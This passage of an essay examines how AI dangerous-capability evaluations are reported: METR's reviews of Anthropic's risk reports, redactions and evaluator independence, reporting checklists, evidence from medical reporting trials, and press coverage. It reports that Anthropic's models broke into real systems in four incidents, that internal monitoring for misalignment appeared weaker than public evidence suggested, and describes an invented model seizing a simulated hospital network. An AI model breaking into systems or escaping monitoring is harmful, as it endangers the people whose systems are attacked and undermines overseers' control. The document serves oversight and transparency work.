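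CyberScoop was too reassuring. It inferred that the companies' technology isn't close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography, though it also noted that nobody had revealed whether the weaknesses were partial or total. A complete break might pose no immediate threat to the public as long as only two companies and a few governments knew how to carry it out.

### What METR saw that the public did not

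Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August with some parts removed, argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes read the internal version and assessed this claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training.

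After reading examples missing from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could have reached the same conclusion as the reviewers about the overall risk but trusted the monitoring too much, a mistake that would become more serious with more capable models. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they couldn't check it against the underlying records.

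METR later reviewed another part of the same report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Publicly, Anthropic said the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording would have been equally consistent with 1.97 or 1.2.

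METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had much better access when it estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

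Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't use that evidence to judge the estimate themselves.

Preparing evidence for outsiders can also expose a company's mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

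### Who controls what the evaluator publishes?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR's reviews later that year covered only Anthropic.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| February to March pilot | Withdraw partway or redact non-public information, but not approve the final report | No redaction was important to the conclusions unless the report noted it |
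| October misalignment review | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change |
| November assessment of AI research | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

Anthropic has since given up its veto over the work of the METR team inside the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team's six members can publish their conclusions without the company's approval. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

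A company that can veto the publication of reviews can distort the public record without changing the text of any review. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, five of them critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reviews, two of them critical, and may never learn that the others existed. Redaction is less misleading if evaluators can disclose it and say whether their conclusions depend on what was removed.

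The reason for a redaction matters too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company said its November redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who fears a race between AI companies might consider that a safety reason, but the same redactions would also serve a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets. If evaluators could state the reason for each redaction, readers could tell how much of the secrecy was meant to prevent attacks.

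### Can an approved evaluator be independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

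METR's published reviews are evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and the October and November reviews were also critical. But an evaluator that fears losing access may soften a judgement without outsiders noticing, and these reviews can't rule that out.

Some terms reduce an evaluator's dependence on the developer. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company. Using several evaluators also helps, because one that is too friendly to the company may stand out. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR.

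Publishing the evidence makes readers less dependent on the evaluator's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants outsiders to see enough evidence to form their own views. They could then recognise a weak investigation, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Anthropic's November redactions show that even an evaluator with this aim can fall far short of it.

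None of these terms prevents a company from ending an evaluator's access. A contract could guarantee access for a fixed period and require the company to explain publicly if it ended access early. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, so a bank can't dismiss them for writing a critical report. METR would need similar legal protection for the comparison to hold.

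## What should evaluation reports, press releases and news stories state?

Most outsiders can't repeat a dangerous capability test, so they depend on what its report states. Researchers and governments have published several lists of what these reports should include, and the lists largely agree. In 2025, researchers compared three company reports with one of these lists and found large gaps in all three. Evidence from medicine suggests that such lists help most when an expert checks a draft and asks for what is missing. It also suggests that cautious press releases get about as much news coverage as bold ones.

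### What the existing standards ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society before drawing up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Under the checklist, a report should state what threat a test relates to, how testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how the model and human experts performed. It should also state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and what evidence would overturn its conclusion. Including these criteria makes it harder for a company to decide what a score means after seeing it.

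*Frontier Lag*, the audit of outdated models in academic research, proposes a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. The checklist focuses on the model's version and on settings such as reasoning mode, tools, scaffold and prompts. Researchers can use it alone or add it to a medical standard, such as those for clinical trials of AI.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects details from existing databases so that testers don't have to fill in another form. The software shows readers whether a result includes the settings needed to repeat it, how complete its documentation is, who reported it, and whether it is comparable with other results. It also traces each score to a particular part of a benchmark. A score of 0.994 on "MATH", for example, may come from only the advanced questions in a 500-question version.

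The UK AI Security Institute's checklist, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, is more about running tests than reporting them. Under the protocol, researchers should choose a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against leaked answers, fix obvious failures in the set-up, and record both the methods that worked and those that didn't. The institute also considers which attackers could use each method, since a novice may lack the skill or computing power for an elaborate scaffold.

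In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to state the test's purpose and methods, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. The guidance applies to any evaluator, including companies, governments and academics.

The table shows where each detail appears most clearly.

| Detail | Standards that name it |
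|---|---|
| Purpose of the test or the threat behind it | STREAM, Canada's guidance, Evaluation Cards |
| Model version and settings | STREAM, VERSIO-AI, Canada's guidance, Evaluation Cards |
| Safeguards active during the test | STREAM |
| Prompts, tools and scaffold | STREAM (as elicitation), VERSIO-AI, UK checklist |
| Comparison with people or another baseline | STREAM, Evaluation Cards |
| Number of runs | STREAM |
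| Uncertainty | STREAM, Canada's guidance |
| Evidence that would overturn the conclusion | STREAM |
| Conflicts of interest | Canada's guidance |

The standards also all recommend that evaluators keep some details secret. Canada's guidance distinguishes what evaluators can tell the public, what they can share with trusted bodies such as governments, and what only the developer needs to know. To protect readers, STREAM recommends that if a company withholds a detail, an independent body that has seen it provide a statement for the report.

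### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that match what potential attackers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A company would not meet this rule if it tested its model with a tiny token budget when criminals could use a much larger one.

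However, the public may not see the evidence. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies send their safety report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* preserves commercial confidentiality for these submissions and calls for more detailed reporting where the risk is greater.

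California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and to disclose any involvement of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law's requirements are much broader than STREAM's, so a company could probably satisfy them without saying how many attempts a model needed.

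The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A misleading announcement therefore isn't necessarily illegal.

### How company reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and tests graded by software, so the audit counts 23. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, another eight were only partly met, and the remaining seven were not met by any report.

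The reporting on individual tests was worse, because each company reported different details. The Gemini report met, even partly, at most five of the 19 applicable criteria for any test. The Opus report met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory protocols but eight of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. None of the companies gave an example question, a full account of how it elicited the model's capabilities or the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

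Missing details made some results hard to interpret. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others. That comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had.

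The o3 report could have led readers to underestimate progress. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. When the test's developer, SecureBio, later required models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference between the models, as it did for another test whose format it had changed.

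Anthropic said one private 33-question test covered "biological weapons" and specific steps in making them. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions required simple facts or difficult planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with any dangerous parts removed.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the audit provides a baseline and doesn't show whether companies ignored the standard. Reed and colleagues chose companies whose reports were unusually detailed, so other companies' reports would probably have scored lower. All three auditors had helped write STREAM, though they invited the companies to dispute their findings. The auditors judged what the reports disclosed, so a bad test described well could have scored higher than a good test described poorly.

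### Later audits

No one appears to have published a repeat of this audit with newer system cards. In the closest large study, Reuel and colleagues used software to survey 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had no second result to compare it with. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Most of these benchmarks don't test dangerous capabilities. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the databases don't cover.

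Other assessments look at companies more broadly. *Frontier Lag* cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' openness. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI came first for risk assessment because of its wider range of tests and its work with outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades overall. These grades combine many aspects of safety, so they don't show whether a particular hacking result was reported in enough detail.

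### Do reporting standards work?

The best-known checklist of this kind in medicine is CONSORT, which since 1996 has listed what researchers should report about a randomised trial. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, and five of these differences were statistically significant. For example, their trial reports were 81% more likely to explain how researchers had concealed which treatment group the next patient would join.

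None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so better journals may have been more likely to endorse the checklist. Three members of the review team also ran the CONSORT group. Reporting was often incomplete even in journals that endorsed the checklist. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) still calls the reporting of trials inadequate.

Experiments have since tested ways of getting researchers to follow the checklists. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) emailed reviewers a list of ten important items to check. In a trial with seven journals, the published papers adequately reported 69.3% of the items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they didn't. The confidence interval for the difference was −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points. In a second trial, on plans for future studies, the figures were 46.1%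 with the email and 45.6% without it. The reminders may have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

A more active approach, tested by Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, did better. A researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight items in each paper and wrote specific requests, which the editor sent to the paper's authors with the reviewers' comments. These papers adequately reported 7.0 of the eight items on average, compared with 5.7 for the others. After adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, the difference was 1.43 items (interval 0.31 to 2.58).

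That trial had only 24 papers, all from one journal, and the researchers had to estimate scores for six that the journal rejected. It is still informative when compared with the email reminders, which made a general request to check ten items. Such a request is easy to ignore, while authors who want to be published have a good reason to answer a precise question from an editor. AI companies have no editor, so an outside evaluator or regulator would have to ask the questions.

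### Can a press release make the news more accurate?

Sumner and colleagues found that exaggeration in health news tends to accompany exaggeration in press releases, but that doesn't prove that better releases would improve the news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether they would, using 312 releases from nine UK press offices. They randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For the second, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group received both suggestions, and the fourth received only a trivial change of wording.

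Press offices could reject the suggestions, so the researchers analysed the results in two ways. They compared the groups as assigned, which keeps the benefit of randomisation, and they also compared releases by their final content.

| Outcome in the news | With and without the suggestion | With and without the wording in the final release |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
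| Main claim matches the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| Story has a statement about cause and effect | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

In the randomised comparison, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from the group that received both suggestions. The trial therefore did not show that suggesting careful wording changes the claims or caveats in news stories.

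It was also a weak test of careful wording, because most press offices were already careful. Among releases about observational studies, 82% had a cautious main claim without a suggestion and 91% had one after a suggestion, so there was little difference for journalists to respond to.

The differences in the last column are much larger, but they don't come from a randomised comparison. A study that gets a careful press release may also attract careful reporters. Still, stories almost never included a statement about cause and effect unless the release did, and reporters are known to work from releases, so some of the statements probably came from the releases.

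Press offices may also be improving for other reasons. Statements of this kind appeared in under 10% of releases about observational studies before the trial and in over 30% of the drafts submitted during it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that overstatement fell after researchers began to study the problem. The timing suggests that public scrutiny helps, but doesn't prove it.

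### How slanted stories affect readers

There is stronger evidence that the wording of a news story affects what readers believe. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) rewrote 30 real stories that exaggerated the benefits of drugs. They removed the slant and added cautions, such as a note that few drugs tested on animals reach patients. They then randomly gave each of 900 people one story, in either its original or its rewritten form, and asked them to rate the chance that the drug would benefit patients from 0 to 10.

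| Type of study in the story | Original story | Rewritten story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Early trial without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The rewriting both removed exaggeration and added cautions, so the trials can't show which mattered more. The readers were members of an online patient community, mostly women over 50, and only about 1% of the people invited took part.

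Spin also influences experts. A review called *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes an earlier trial in which cancer researchers read abstracts with or without spin. Those who read the abstracts with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial, although they also thought the study was less rigorous. The effect was smaller than among patients, perhaps because researchers are used to judging such claims.

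These trials tested exaggerated benefits. Exaggerated dangers probably influence readers too, but nobody appears to have run the same experiment with stories about dangerous AI.

### A short standard for evaluators

STREAM suits long technical reports, but a shorter standard is more practical for every published claim, including a blog post about a single striking episode. In the table, "evidence" means that a study, comparison or calculation has shown that the detail can change a result or its interpretation. "Judgement" means that the item rests on individual cases or reasoning.

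| What to state | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and test dates | Evidence | o1 and o3 scored 35% and 44% on the same virology test |
| Testers' access and active safeguards | Judgement | A refusal can look like an inability |
| Prompts and hints | Evidence | Models that missed a software flaw in a whole file could identify it when shown one function |
| Any human help during the run | Judgement | In the TaskRabbit run, a researcher's hint got the model moving again |
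| Scaffold and tools | Evidence | One model's score varied by at least 14 points between scaffolds |
| Token budget | Evidence | A larger budget raised estimated hacking time horizons from about 2 to 14 hours |
| Attempts and successes | Evidence | The same auditing runs give a score of 44%, 69% or 87%, depending on how testers count |
| Baseline | Evidence | 69% of novices with AI succeeded at cell culture, but so did 55% without it |
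| Defences left out of the test | Judgement | A real target may detect or block an attack |
| Uncertainty | Evidence | In an example from Canada's guidance, 83 correct answers out of 100 could reflect a true rate of 74% to 89% |
| What the result does not show | Judgement | Readers may apply a result to models and settings that nobody tested |

If an item doesn't apply, the evaluator should say so. A line such as "We had no comparison group" prevents readers from assuming there was one.

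*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale that evaluators could use to report how much access they had. It ranges from using the model only from the outside, with minimal information about it, to examining its internal workings, with comprehensive information. The paper also treats the time available as a separate part of access, since a team with full access for two days may find less than a team with partial access for two months.

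A company that uses a test to justify releasing a model should also state which result would have changed its decision, which is an item in STREAM. It should do so before the test if possible. Without this statement, readers can't tell whether any score would have stopped the release.

### Press offices and journalists

A press office should first make sure that a release's headline and main claim are neither stronger nor more reassuring than the report's conclusion. This matters because slanted wording changes readers' beliefs, as the Boutron trials show, and news stories tend to repeat the claims in press releases, though the randomised evidence that changing a release changes the news is still weak.

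The second rule is to put the most important limits in the opening lines. Adams and colleagues usually placed their statements in the body of the press release, and only about one in five news stories included one. Moving the limits higher might help, but no trial has tested that, so where to put them is a matter of judgement.

The third rule, also a judgement, is that a press release should declare the company's interests. It should state whether the company built the model, ran the test or sells a product that protects against the danger, and whether the company paid the outside experts quoted.

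Reporters can start from a point made in a guide by the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind Evaluation Cards: a company's score on a safety benchmark is "a claim, not an audited fact". Useful questions include:

- Which version of the model did this, and can the public use it?
- What did people give the model, including hints, passwords and corrections?
- How many times did it try, and who chose the examples in the announcement?
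- How well did people manage without it, or with an older model?
- Was anyone defending the target?
- Who outside the company has seen the full evidence, and could the company edit what they published?
- If the model failed, did the testers use a current model, suitable tools and a large enough budget?

The last question is meant to prevent understatement. The choice of questions is a judgement, although several cover details that studies have shown to matter.

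News outlets should also follow up. Newspapers reported very few of the failed replications of medical findings they had once covered, which shows that corrections don't reach readers automatically. When a company promises to publish details later, a reporter can note the date and check whether it did. If another team contradicts the result, the outlet should add a note to the original story, because people will keep finding it through search engines. No one has tested whether a formal duty to do this would work.

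### A headline rewritten

Suppose that an invented company called Merrow publishes a test of its newest model, and a newspaper runs this story:

> **AI can now shut down hospitals, developer warns**
>
> A powerful new AI has learned to seize control of hospital networks without human help, its developer revealed on Tuesday, raising fears for patients.

Merrow's report describes 20 attempts on a simulated hospital network, of which six succeeded. The company's previous model failed all 20. The network had no defenders, and Merrow's staff gave the model a working login. They had also switched off the safeguards planned for the public version. Merrow sells security software to hospitals, and nobody outside the company has checked the test. A story that met the standard could begin:

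> **AI model takes over simulated hospital network in 6 of 20 tries**
>
> An unreleased AI model took control of a simulated hospital network in six of 20 attempts, its developer, Merrow, said on Tuesday. The company's previous model failed every time. Merrow's staff gave the new model a working login and switched off its usual safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The test doesn't show whether the model could take over a real hospital's systems. Merrow sells security software to hospitals, and no outside group has checked its results.

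The new wording is longer but still leads with the news. The model's exact version, scaffold and token budget can go further down, along with the uncertainty. With six successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%.

A reassuring headline could mislead just as badly. "AI fails most attempts to hack hospital" would be accurate, because 14 of the 20 attempts in the same test failed, but it would omit that an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

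### Cost, box-ticking and ignored warnings

Checking a report is little work compared with running a large laboratory trial, though small teams may object that they don't have the resources for so much reporting. In the trial by Blanco and colleagues, checking eight items took an average of 87 minutes per paper. At that rate per test, a system card with 12 tests would take about 17 hours. Checking it against all of STREAM, which has nearly three times as many items, might take around 50 hours.

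Testers also already have most of the facts that the short standard requires, such as the prompt and the number of attempts. Finding a human baseline or repeating a long test can be expensive, but a team can meet the standard by reporting that it did neither. It is reasonable to hold larger companies to a stricter standard, and the EU code already lets small companies comply in a simplified way.

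The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer, because a company could fill in every item and still run a poor test or give false answers. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. Canada's guidance warns that overly rigid rules can encourage evaluators to game them. The trials of email reminders also suggest that a checklist alone changes little.

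Outside checks are the best remedy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent auditors who have secure access to a company's private information and verify its safety claims and methods. Auditors could choose a few reported results without warning and compare them with the original logs, as financial auditors check a sample of transactions. A completed checklist would help them, because a false statement about the number of attempts is easier to detect when it is specific.

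The evidence on news coverage is fairly reassuring for anyone who fears that a heavily qualified warning about AI risk will lead nobody to act. In the randomised comparison by Adams and colleagues, 55% of press releases got coverage whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims. When they suggested explicit statements about cause and effect, 53% got coverage, compared with 56% without that suggestion. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though a small loss of coverage is possible.

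Cautions didn't make readers dismiss the findings either. In the Boutron trials, people who read the careful stories still rated the drugs about five or six out of ten on average. Adams and colleagues cite other research in which caveats made scientists seem less confident but didn't reduce readers' interest. None of these studies measured whether officials or companies act on a warning, which matters more for dangerous capabilities.

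A warning can give firm advice even when the evidence is uncertain. Merrow could state that it doesn't know whether its model would succeed against a real hospital, and still advise hospitals to change old passwords and install security updates that week. If the danger is urgent, it could immediately publish a few lines giving the model's name, the success rate and the main limits, then set a date for the full report.
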